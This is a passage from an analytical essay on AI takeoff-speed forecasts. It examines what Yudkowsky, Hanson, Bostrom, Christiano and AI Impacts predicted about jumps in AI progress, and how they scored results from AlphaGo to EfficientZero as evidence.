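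Yudkowsky accepted all the factors Hanson listed as affecting how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. They included "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, which widens the lead, as well as leaks of information and firms' need for inputs from one another, which narrow it. Readers could mistake this agreement for a prediction about jumps, but it concerns only leads. A laboratory that improves steadily at twice the pace of its rivals gains a large lead without any jump, and if every laboratory copies a breakthrough within a month, the field has jumped but nobody is ahead for long.

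The same confusion affects attempts to score the debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* identifies five predictions that it considers relatively easy to judge. It favours Yudkowsky on two of them, that the hand-built knowledge base Cyc was not a promising route to AI and that AI would come before emulations of human brains. It favours Hanson on the other three: that AI systems would be able to share what they had learned, that improvements in one project would help other projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal. So both men did commit themselves about the years before takeoff. But only the question about computing power has much to do with whether progress is smooth, and that connection is indirect. (The review also failed to find in the book a prediction that Yudkowsky later remembered making there.)

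### Bostrom's steady line

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the book that introduced most people to fast takeoff, defines takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. That definition excludes the years before human level, so its account of fast takeoff doesn't provide the missing forecast of early jumps.

His diagram of a takeoff does include those years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two moments in the diagram when the rate of progress changes suddenly. One is around the human baseline, when AI can do every cognitive task a human can. The other is the "crossover", when AI begins to contribute most of its own improvement. The slope is "fairly constant" up to the human baseline.

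*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds a second curve to this diagram for a takeoff that is fast but continuous. On that curve, progress speeds up steadily before AI reaches human level, because AI can help a little with research before it can help a lot. For the same research difficulty, human-level AI also arrives sooner than on the first curve.

Neither curve has a jump below human level, so an observer could not tell them apart by counting jumps in those years. They differ in acceleration, so smooth progress would fit Bostrom's line better if its pace were constant and the gradualist's curve better if it kept getting faster. This difference deserves little weight, since Bostrom may have drawn a straight line only to show what comes after it. Still, premise 1 would lead us to expect the opposite of a steady slope in the most famous book about fast takeoff.

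### What the gradualists said about jumps

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contains the firmest prediction of smooth progress, but the prediction is about usefulness. In his reply to the chimpanzee argument, he argues that because developers will be optimising for usefulness, "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear". He adds that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". A sudden leap on a benchmark that no one had worked on would therefore be ordinary on his view.

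He also described what he thought the other side expected. In his essay's fast scenario, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. When he posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that other people were imagining a world that "looks kind of like 2018", except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. So the leading critic of abrupt takeoff understood it to predict little change beforehand. By that account, years in which AI has little effect on the economy count slightly in favour of the abrupt view, or at least not against it.

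But Christiano did think some jumps would be evidence. In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested looking through the history of algorithms for sudden reductions in how quickly running time grows with problem size. A discovery would count only if it sped up the problems people were already solving by a factor of perhaps 100. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that he knew of no examples with significant economic impact. He added that if such cases were common, that would probably change his view a lot, and that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

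AI Impacts made a similar commitment for AI itself. It measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. By that measure, a 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs was worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years on metrics that people care about seemed rare across all of technology. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases.

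AI Impacts then considered the claim that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play several board games with the same method, was such a jump. It had not investigated the claim, but it wrote that if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial discontinuity, on a measure people had already been trying to improve, "we would consider more discontinuities around AGI more likely". One reason is that the observed rate of jumps would be higher. The other is that a jump would suggest the popular expectation of sudden progress was well founded, even though AI Impacts had found no good explicit argument for it. Together, they could justify a bigger update than the change in the rate alone.

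*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) helps explain the second reason. Grace, who started the collection of arguments for AI Impacts, wrote that she didn't find any of them very compelling yet. But she thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had considered the question gave substantial probability to a takeoff by one small group. If you suspect that other people know something you don't, a jump is evidence that they do.

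The conditions are sensible. A jump matters less when hardly anyone had been trying. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* offers this as one explanation for the sudden arrival of the aeroplane, since very little of the world's research effort was going into flight when the Wright brothers made their breakthroughs. And if AlphaZero was the only jump among many fronts, AI Impacts was not sure that it made other jumps much more likely. AI Impacts published the page in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, so some of the wording may be later than 2018.

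The same page includes arguments for abrupt takeoff that give no reason to expect early jumps. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, and that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be that algorithm. The remaining work would then be mostly accumulating hardware, which one would ordinarily expect to give continuous progress. Another is that AI research may pass through stages that are useless on their own, as half a word processor would be. AI Impacts found both arguments weak, but someone who believed either could expect an abrupt takeoff after years without jumps.

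### The evidence readers asked for in 2017

People rarely say in advance what would change their minds about takeoff. One exception is a 2017 LessWrong discussion below Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero. One reader asked Hanson, and anyone who agreed with him, what evidence would convince them that AGI would go foom, and another asked what would convince people that it wouldn't.

One reader, who found Hanson's view more convincing but was still uncertain, said two things would move him somewhat strongly towards Yudkowsky: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and homogeneous, and long-run data showing AI systems "gradually increasing in capability without any increase in complexity". Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that this was a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence.

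The second criterion counts smooth progress as evidence for abrupt takeoff. Hanson's case depends on broad ability needing a great mass of detail, which no single team could assemble alone. If simple systems just keep getting more capable, that detail may be unnecessary, and one team might find the last piece by itself. This evidence could come in while progress remained gradual. The earlier table of jumps, smooth progress and stalls raised the possibility that smooth progress might slightly support the abrupt view. That possibility is more than an artifact of the table's numbers, and someone who leaned towards Hanson stated a version of it in 2017.

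Another reader, answering the question about evidence against foom, imagined researchers working hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture. If those networks did not perform much better, he would take it as evidence against. (Somebody asked him how to tell a change of weights from a change of architecture, which suggests that the test would have been hard to apply.)

A third reader was unsure about takeoff speed and listed four findings that would convince him it was fast:

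- The ability to bring about a paradigm shift is a general skill, and not mainly a matter of being in the right place at the right time.
- People differ in their ability at economically important tasks mainly because some learn better from trial and error, and less because some draw better on the surrounding culture.
- Computers need much less information than humans to find patterns in research.
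- Human thought is the bottleneck in important research, taking up something like 90% of the time.

None of the seven criteria these three people gave is a jump in AI progress or the lack of one. Three commenters are a small sample, and they had just been reading about Go. But if most people in the dispute had thought of early jumps as the obvious test, at least one of the three would probably have mentioned jumps when asked directly.

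A fourth commenter, who leaned towards abrupt takeoff, thought human-level AI was likely to be a discrete research target that brings all its capabilities at once, and that before reaching it "you might not get many useful precursor or spin-off technologies". His forecast of little visible effect is one of the clearer ones from that side about the years before human-level AI.

### The passages side by side

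| Author and event | Short quotation | Before or after the threshold | What it makes more likely | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008), an AI begins to improve itself | "no good indicator of things to come" | After | A later break in the trend | Firmly |
| Yudkowsky (2008), humans outstrip chimpanzees | "once the last gear is added" | At the threshold | A jump in impact, with little effect earlier | Lightly, in his own word |
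| Yudkowsky (2008 and 2011), researchers find the missing insights | "mostly about deep insights" | Before and at the threshold | Early jumps, if each insight shows | By implication |
| Yudkowsky (2013), better algorithms drive an explosion | "returns on algorithms to dominate" | Mostly after | Early jumps, slightly | By weak implication |
| Hanson (2008), tools become effective | "thousands of small insights" | Before | Smooth progress | Firmly |
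| Hanson (2008), tools improve one another | "usually run out quickly" | Before | Short bursts | Firmly |
| Hanson (2011), AI succeeds as hardware gets cheaper | "implement old methods more vigorously" | Before | Smooth progress | Fairly firmly |
| Bostrom (2014), AI approaches human level | "fairly constant", as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the slope | Before | Smooth progress | Weakly, from a diagram |
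| LessWrong commenter (2017), research approaches AGI | "might not get many useful precursor or spin-off technologies" | Before | Little visible effect | Tentatively |
| LessWrong reader (2017), simple systems keep improving | "without any increase in complexity" | Before | No forecast, but smooth progress would support foom | Firmly |
| Christiano (2018), developers optimise for usefulness | "much more likely to be linear" | Before | Smooth progress in usefulness | Firmly |
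| Christiano (2018), features that nobody optimises | "change rapidly all the time" | Before | Jumps on neglected measures | Firmly |
| AI Impacts (2018), a substantial jump in recent AI | "more discontinuities around AGI more likely" | Before | No forecast, but a jump would support the abrupt view | Firmly, with conditions |

### How far premise 1 can rest on the texts

In the table, only Yudkowsky's passages on insight and algorithms seem to show a believer in abrupt takeoff expecting jumps before the threshold. Even there, readers have to supply the timetable and assume that each insight would be visible when it arrived. His argument from self-improvement implies nothing about the early years, except that it suggests weak self-improvers fizzle out. *Superintelligence* either makes no prediction about those years or leans slightly toward smooth progress. The chimpanzee argument and the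 LessWrong commenter's discrete research target suggest that AI will have little visible effect until near the end.

So a critic who quotes these works can at most make premise 1 plausible. Someone who believes that about ten insights separate us from human-level AI might naturally describe a startling advance as one of the ten. But this is a guess, and another reader of the same pages could guess that he would call the advance narrow and wait for the last insight. These works also come from a handful of people, mostly one person, while premise 1 is a claim about everyone who expected abrupt takeoff.

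The texts give more support to premise 2, the claim that early jumps would have been real evidence, and that support comes mainly from people who doubted abrupt takeoff. Before they knew whether any jumps would come, AI Impacts and Christiano both described jumps that would move them towards the abrupt view. They can therefore move the other way if none came, but only a little, because AI Impacts thought that large jumps were rare in any technology, and the absence of something rare is weak evidence. Their commitment doesn't bind Yudkowsky, who hadn't made a similar one and had already refused to count Engelbart.

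People can also treat early jumps as evidence for a theory that implies nothing about them. Someone who has written for years about what happens at the threshold might still cite a dramatic result well below it as support. We have to look at how believers in abrupt takeoff reacted to actual dramatic results to find out whether they would have done this.

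## How both sides scored the advances of 2016–2021

Between 2016 and 2021, several results surprised people who follow AI, and both sides of the takeoff dispute wrote about what they thought the results showed. These reactions are better evidence on premise 1 than the older texts, because they show how people responded to apparent leaps.

People in this debate used the results to argue for four claims: that simple general methods are enough for powerful AI, that capability can rise fast, that one laboratory can get far ahead of the rest, and that takeoff will be abrupt. Someone could accept the first three and still expect gradual takeoff, for instance because they think the leading laboratory's systems will transform the economy for years before they can do anything overwhelming. So we need to ask which claim each result supports.

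### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky (2016) gave his view after the second game, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, everything about AlphaGo fitted the "local" model he had defended against Hanson, in which one project with a big insight leaps ahead of everyone else.

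Yudkowsky's main evidence was how little DeepMind had borrowed. AlphaGo's core resembled the company's Atari player, a single program that had learned dozens of games from screen pixels. DeepMind did reuse a well-known search method, but as far as he knew, it had ignored most of the refinements in existing Go programs and had not worked with the firms that sold them. In 2008 he had pointed out to Hanson that AI companies weren't trading specialised modules with one another, and Hanson had answered that this would change once AI stopped being terrible. AI had improved by 2016, but Yudkowsky saw no more trade than before.

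Yudkowsky also stressed speed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation. He wrote that AI makes more big jumps as it becomes more powerful, and that the field was entering a "jumpy unpredictable phase" even though it was "not even in the recursive regime yet".

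This is much closer to premise 2 than anything he wrote from 2008 to 2013. He expects jumps before AI starts to improve itself and more of them as AI gets stronger, and he treats AlphaGo as a rough illustration of what might happen later.

Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated his post. He had argued that AI spends very little time near human level, and wrote that the period when machines roughly equalled the best humans at Go "was a week in late January". After the loss he allowed that the range in which a machine is partly superhuman, but a human can still find its flaws and sometimes win, "may be generally wider than I thought". He made this concession within days, and it matters for takeoff because a wide range would give people more time to react.

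Replying on his blog, Hanson granted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make one product much better with a single innovation. But nations grow more steadily than firms, because a nation's output combines the work of many teams that share what they learn. He thought AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a single product's, whereas a Go program is about as narrow as ordinary software. A big leap at Go might therefore not be unusual. He said the way to convince sceptics like him was to compile a formal dataset of software projects and find a class of AI programs with unusually broad scope and unusually lumpy gains.

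One of his readers offered a little data of this kind from Arimaa, another board game in which a computer had recently beaten the human champion. The winning program had gained about 400 points of playing strength in a year. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were small. This roughly matches the distribution Hanson expected, but the data come from only one program.

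AlphaGo is decent evidence that one laboratory can leap ahead in a narrow field without buying expertise from others, and Hanson didn't really dispute this. It supports abrupt takeoff only to the extent that broad ability is like skill at Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on a large database of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games or hand-built features. It used one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions, and reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself.

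Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, calls AlphaGo Zero's success "an element of evidence" for his position over Hanson's. DeepMind discarded the Go tactics that people had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age, and the program played better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains in many domains at once, and no single laboratory was supposed to pull so far ahead. He also noted that machines went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach in about two years. He concluded that you "don’t even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

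Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, while the real world may be full of vital facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn. He suggested that anyone relying on this assumption write it down and watch for evidence against it.

Yudkowsky also admits in the essay that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He was therefore claiming support from an outcome he had bet against. This isn't necessarily a fallacy, because an outcome that surprises you can still surprise your opponent more, but he was not reporting a successful prediction.

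Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He considered AlphaGo Zero an admirable addition and expected more. But he argued that people solve most software problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that the main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. He had claimed that simple tools would not be enough, not that nobody would find another, so one more could not be much evidence either way. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

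A reader complained that Hanson was treating the result as essentially no evidence. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and N + 1. If he and Yudkowsky expected such tools to turn up at about the same rate, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But DeepMind had done more than add a tool. It had also improved performance by removing complicated parts, as one critic noted. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that strong systems need a lot of detail, although Hanson's idea was about broad systems and Go is narrow. Another reader saw AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, after similar successes with image recognition and Atari games, which is a better argument than one that relies on Go alone.

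AlphaGo Zero mostly supports the claims that simple methods suffice for at least some hard problems and that gains can be fast without self-improvement. To infer abrupt takeoff from this, you also have to believe that a few simple tools will be enough for broad competence.

Yudkowsky also granted that his old argument had emphasised recursive self-improvement, and that AlphaGo Zero was neither self-improving in that sense nor general. But he insisted that we can still learn about the speed of capability gains from systems like it. This matters for 2019–2024 because the same reasoning must apply whether gains are sudden or gradual.

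### How far ahead of trend Go was

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was significantly overestimating the jump, though neither man had measured it. A week later, in September 2021, the two discussed the question with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress.

Christiano started from a stone, the advantage that one handicap move gives a weaker Go player, which he used as a unit of skill. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's reckoning, the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained about one of those stones. This is close to trend. But DeepMind kept going, and its later system was about eight stones stronger again. (Christiano calls this system AlphaZero, but the paper he cites is the one on AlphaGo Zero.)

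He then redid the calculation in Elo points, which rate players by their results against each other. The later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year. It arrived after five years, so it was 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. This left seven to nine years, and he later raised his best guess to about ten. He agreed that this was a lot more than the five he had started with.

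Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go progress in stones. He thought Elo was the obvious choice, and he worried that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The worry is a good one in general, and AlphaGo's jump did look bigger in Elo, as Christiano himself calculated and reported.

The ten-year jump in Go is roughly the size AI Impacts had called rare, so by its standards the jump might count as evidence for the abrupt view, but only if people had already been trying to improve Go programs. Christiano thinks hardly anyone had. In his view, Go programs improved quickly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, which can't happen in a field where large laboratories already compete.

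Yudkowsky accepts much of this description but draws the opposite lesson. In his exchange with Christiano, he says that no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. He thinks that major advances very often come from areas where few people have invested, and that AGI may too. The two mainly disagree about whether many people will have invested in the path to AGI, which the example of Go can't settle.

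### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few written examples. The same year, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing other methods of finding them.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that the sort of person who is taken in by Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". He thought events had refuted several of Hanson's expectations: that AI would stay specialised, that progress at things like Go would be smooth, and that somebody else would have a system 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. AlphaFold 2 shocked even researchers who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold, and Yudkowsky attributed this to DeepMind's unique skill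 at combining many ideas in one complicated system.

If he is right about the facts, AlphaFold 2 is evidence that one laboratory can lead and GPT-3 is evidence that simple methods can produce general ability, but neither is direct evidence about takeoff.

Christiano called the remark about being caught flatfooted condescending and thought it was wrong. He said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo was "very unsurprising". His view of AlphaGo fits his estimate that the original version was near the trend, but it fits AlphaGo Zero less well. He added that it was hard to say who had been caught flatfooted unless both were willing to state predictions in advance.

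Yudkowsky agreed that advance predictions were needed, but argued that Christiano couldn't claim credit just for being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had worked on OpenAI's language models and had clearly predicted the result. By that standard, Yudkowsky doesn't earn much credit either, since he has written that he was unpleasantly surprised by how fast such systems improve with more computing power.

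Christiano said little about AlphaFold 2. He didn't know what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and he guessed that its economic value was fairly small. He would be surprised if a research budget produced something worth far more than it cost, but even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case that somebody had picked because it worked well. This standard follows from his claim that usefulness will rise smoothly, though not every technical measure will. But his verdict was offhand, on a field he hadn't looked into, so it provides little reason to rule out AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample.

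The two also focused on different questions about GPT-3. In the conversation with Cotra, Yudkowsky asked how one would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in quality many people felt. Christiano wanted to discuss some application instead, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2 and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". Yudkowsky agreed that it had very few uses. He compared it to a car that drives itself well in only 99% of situations and is therefore worth almost nothing.

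The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on the exchange, argued that GPT-3 shocked people because existing trends continued as models got bigger, after many researchers had dismissed simply scaling them up. Christiano agreed that this was the interesting part. If they are right, it is odd to count that surprise as a failure for people who expect smooth progress. Whether GPT-3 also broke a measured trend is a separate question.

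A commenter on LessWrong made a rough check of who was surprised, using old forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, whose users tend to agree with Christiano about takeoff:

- **AlphaGo:** The median forecast that a program would beat a top human at Go in 2016 was about 30% before the news of AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui and 90% after it. On another question, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance against Lee Sedol. But DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the first question opened.
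- **GPT-3:** No question matched it well. In early 2020 forecasters did expect models to become much larger.
- **AlphaFold 2:** From early 2019 forecasters gave more than 80% to a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031. They were probably surprised that it came so early.

The commenter thought these data were too sparse to support many inferences. The data suggest that the timing of AlphaFold 2 somewhat surprised a crowd with gradualist leanings, but they offer little support for the idea that all three results blindsided that crowd.

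### The far side of Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky told Christiano that 2015–2020 had "played out to a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer" on the axis between his views and Hanson's, and he called this "a case of me being wrong". Christiano's impression was that any predictions about those years that one could extract from Yudkowsky's views were much more wrong than right.

Both assessments could be correct. If Hanson is at 0 on a scale and Yudkowsky is at 2, and each expects the outcome to follow a bell curve around his own position with a standard deviation of 1, then an outcome of 3 is e^4, or about 55, times as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's. That outcome would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson, but someone at 3 would have done better than either. We also couldn't infer anything about Christiano from it, because expecting gradual takeoff, as Hanson does, doesn't put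 him at 0.

A single axis also doesn't show how Yudkowsky and Hanson did on different questions. Yudkowsky says he was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalising. This counts against Hanson, who expected general ability to need a mass of detail. But Yudkowsky was also surprised by how much computing power alone could achieve, and Hanson had been closer on that question. When Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Christiano in November 2021, he remarked that many of the interesting recent results came from people spending heavily on computation, which had been much less true in 2008.

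The facts that he scored as a win over Hanson also moved him slightly away from the most abrupt version of his own view. He reasoned that if developers can reach roughly human-level ability by scaling, without self-improvement, the world might stay at that stage for a while before any foom. He thought this more plausible than he had before, although he doubted that it would help.

### EfficientZero

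The November conversation is especially useful because the two men scored a result within days of hearing about it. The result was EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with the game score as its reward. It learned from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained its own program, MuZero, on 200 million frames, so at first sight EfficientZero might need only 1/2,000 as much experience.

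Yudkowsky said that this, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul’s view as applied to modern-day AI". He thought the case important because he considered this research the most AGI-like part of the field and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

He said from the start that he was unsure about the comparison, and it turned out to be misleading. MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level with its 200 million frames. The EfficientZero paper reported a mean score 170% above the previous best at 100,000 frames, but a ratio of scores doesn't measure how far ahead a program is. Yudkowsky wanted to know how many frames an earlier program would have needed to match it. Gwern guessed about four times as many, for the version of MuZero that replays old frames. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who answered that the team had not measured this systematically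 because it would take too much time and computing power.

Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable. He guessed that the state of the art on this problem had improved fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain roughly fit the trend. He suspected that the true gain was above fourfold, which would make it "at least possibly surprising". More importantly, few people had competed to build programs that could learn Atari games from so little experience. DeepMind had not designed MuZero for this problem, and the previous record belonged to a much smaller academic group. That group's program was better at predicting what would happen in a game, while MuZero was better at searching through possible moves. Christiano thought that simply combining the existing methods would have beaten the record by a wide margin.

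He ranked fields by how crowded they were, with EfficientZero's at the least crowded end, language modelling in 2016 further along, and computer vision in 2021 near the most crowded end. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these. He thought jumps become steadily less likely as more people work on a problem, though their probability never reaches zero.

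This reply is risky because people can call almost any field thin after it has jumped. Christiano reduced that risk by saying what would have counted against him. If DeepMind had put in as much effort as the new team and failed, he would have given the new team only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and its success would have been evidence for Yudkowsky. A major commercial application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would have been a serious challenge to his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

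Yudkowsky accepted that the field might be thin but didn't think this helped Christiano much. He argued that if, in 2021, people could neglect an important line of research for two years, they could also neglect the line that leads to AGI. Christiano agreed that his view depends on the decisive work taking place in the mainstream.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn his claim when the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement, and therefore "legit not an update". Meanwhile, DeepMind published similar results, so the small team hadn't pulled ahead.

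On 26 November Christiano claimed credit. His view had led him to expect a modest effect, to doubt that outsiders had overtaken DeepMind, and to suspect that DeepMind didn't care much about the problem. All three now looked right. He said he would have updated towards Yudkowsky if only one of the three had gone his way. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". He blamed the episode partly on his own haste, since exciting news tends to be exaggerated, but granted that his model had allowed a jump that mostly hadn't happened.

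With a fourfold gain, EfficientZero is weak evidence that progress can be fast, and it is no longer much evidence that a small team can get far ahead of DeepMind. It has even less to do with abrupt takeoff. Yudkowsky's draft story of how the world might end began with a new technique that made training about ten times faster. During the conversation, he changed this to a technique that looks like a 20% improvement but makes a new kind of learning work at all. If takeoff begins that way, the size of a benchmark jump matters very little.

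### The two demands for symmetry

On 19 October 2021, Yudkowsky linked to a graph of record results in AI and called it "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", meaning Christiano's view over his own. When Christiano later declined to update much on EfficientZero, Yudkowsky demanded the same treatment for the graph, because most of its records were also in fields that weren't highly profitable. If Christiano's view predicted little about jumps in such fields, people should not count smooth progress in them as support for it.

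This is right as far as it goes. Suppose that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's models of AI research give these chances of a jump in a given field over some period (the numbers are only for illustration):

| Field | Chance of a jump, Yudkowsky's model | Chance of a jump, Christiano's model | A jump multiplies the odds of Yudkowsky's model by | No jump multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
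| Crowded | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.84 |

In the thin field, neither a jump nor smooth progress is strong evidence, so Christiano can't ignore a jump there and then treat one smooth graph as important. But small updates add up, and if ten independent thin fields all progress without a jump, the odds of Yudkowsky's model fall by about half. The demand for symmetry also doesn't affect the evidence from smooth progress in crowded fields, which is where Christiano mostly claims it. He replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually.

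Christiano argued that people should weigh a surprising result against him together with all the occasions when researchers "just make modest progress". He said Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing isolated events to which Christiano gave a probability of 10%, unless Yudkowsky gave them a higher probability and therefore gave a lower one to the boring results that make up the other 90%.

Suppose Yudkowsky's model gives each result a 20% chance of being a surprise, and Christiano's gives it 10%. Each surprise then doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's model relative to Christiano's, and each boring result multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. About six boring results cancel one surprise. Ten results with one surprise multiply the odds by 0.69, which favours Christiano, while ten with two surprises multiply them by 1.56, which favours Yudkowsky. A list of surprises such as AlphaGo, GPT-3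 and AlphaFold 2 is therefore hard to use as evidence without knowing how many results it was drawn from.

Yudkowsky found it hard to supply the probabilities. He thought the future was mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. Whenever he tried to name an event that would test Christiano's view, he felt he was told that the present is too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. Christiano offered to bet on practically anything in AI, and they later found a disagreement about AI in the mathematics olympiad. Until Yudkowsky's expectations are on record, it is difficult to say how much the absence of surprises should count against him.

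### The test applied to each side

Premise 1 now looks well supported for Yudkowsky. He cited AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as evidence when they appeared, and he was ready to treat EfficientZero as a refutation of Christiano. He would probably have cited larger jumps in 2019–2024 as evidence too, had they occurred. Yudkowsky is only one person, though he is the one critics of abrupt takeoff most often have in mind.

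But he cited the results for several claims, and smooth progress is the opposite of only one of them:

| Claim | Results that Yudkowsky cited | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simple general methods suffice | AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 | The best systems need more and more hand-built parts |
| Capability can rise fast | AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero | Gains stay slow even when laboratories invest heavily |
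| One laboratory can lead | AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2 | Several laboratories reach the same level at about the same time |
| Jumps come before the threshold | AlphaGo, and EfficientZero until he withdrew it | Results stay close to trend |

A critic can cite smooth progress as evidence against Yudkowsky's 2016 statement that AI was entering a jumpy phase and, less strongly, against the abrupt takeoff he thought such jumps foreshadowed. Smooth progress isn't evidence against his claim about simple methods, because a simple method can improve smoothly.

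Yudkowsky wasn't entirely one-sided. He retracted part of his post after AlphaGo lost a game, volunteered the graph that favoured Christiano, and conceded the point on EfficientZero. But the sizes of his updates look unbalanced. He said striking results had refuted or falsified the other side, while he counted a graph of smooth trends as an iota of evidence. This is consistent if his view predicts that jumps are rare. But in 2016 he had said that jumps were becoming more common. If he still believed that in 2021, he should have counted smooth trends as more than an iota of evidence against his view.

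Hanson's record has a similar flaw. In 2008 he counted Engelbart's failure as evidence against foom, but in 2017 he thought one striking success by a small team was little evidence either way. Yudkowsky did the reverse, setting Engelbart aside because the feedback loop was too weak and then counting AlphaGo Zero as evidence for foom even though it didn't improve its own algorithms. Each can fairly reply that the two cases bear on different claims, but then neither is much of a test of foom.

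Christiano comes closest to passing the symmetry test. He raised his estimate of the jump in Go, and he wrote that he constantly sees evidence for Yudkowsky's views, such as papers with surprisingly large effects and laboratories that fail to invest in scaling, though he thinks he sees more evidence on the other side. He does worst on EfficientZero, where he claimed credit for a boring outcome in a field he had called thin. He had said in advance that a jump there would not be very surprising, so the boring outcome was at most weak evidence for his view.

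## Whether progress in 2019–2024 was smooth

Premise 3 of the symmetry argument is that progress in 2019–2024 was smooth, with no jumps. Checking it requires a measure of progress and a rule for telling a jump from an ordinary advance. One such rule measures a jump by how many years ahead of trend it is, as in Christiano's estimate that Go programs got about ten years ahead of their trend.

### The size of a jump in years

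AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines how far an advance is ahead of trend as the time it would have taken at the previous rate of progress, minus the time that actually passed. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the device is 95 years ahead of trend.

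AI Impacts counts anything from ten years up as a substantial discontinuity and anything from a hundred years up as a large one. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. (If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point that misses the best line through them isn't very surprising.)

The calculation requires judgment about whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and in which year it began. The researchers don't score an advance with fewer than two earlier data points, because there is no trend to compare it with. They also subtract the years that passed, so if a century without progress is followed by a century's worth in one day, the jump has a size of zero. A field could therefore stall and jump repeatedly and still count as smooth.

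### How rare jumps are

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that this method found ten events with large, robust jumps across 37 technological trends, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Five more events had robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier record was too unclear for this to mean much. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and the average trend had 0.001 of them a year. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers sought out trends that people suspected contained jumps.

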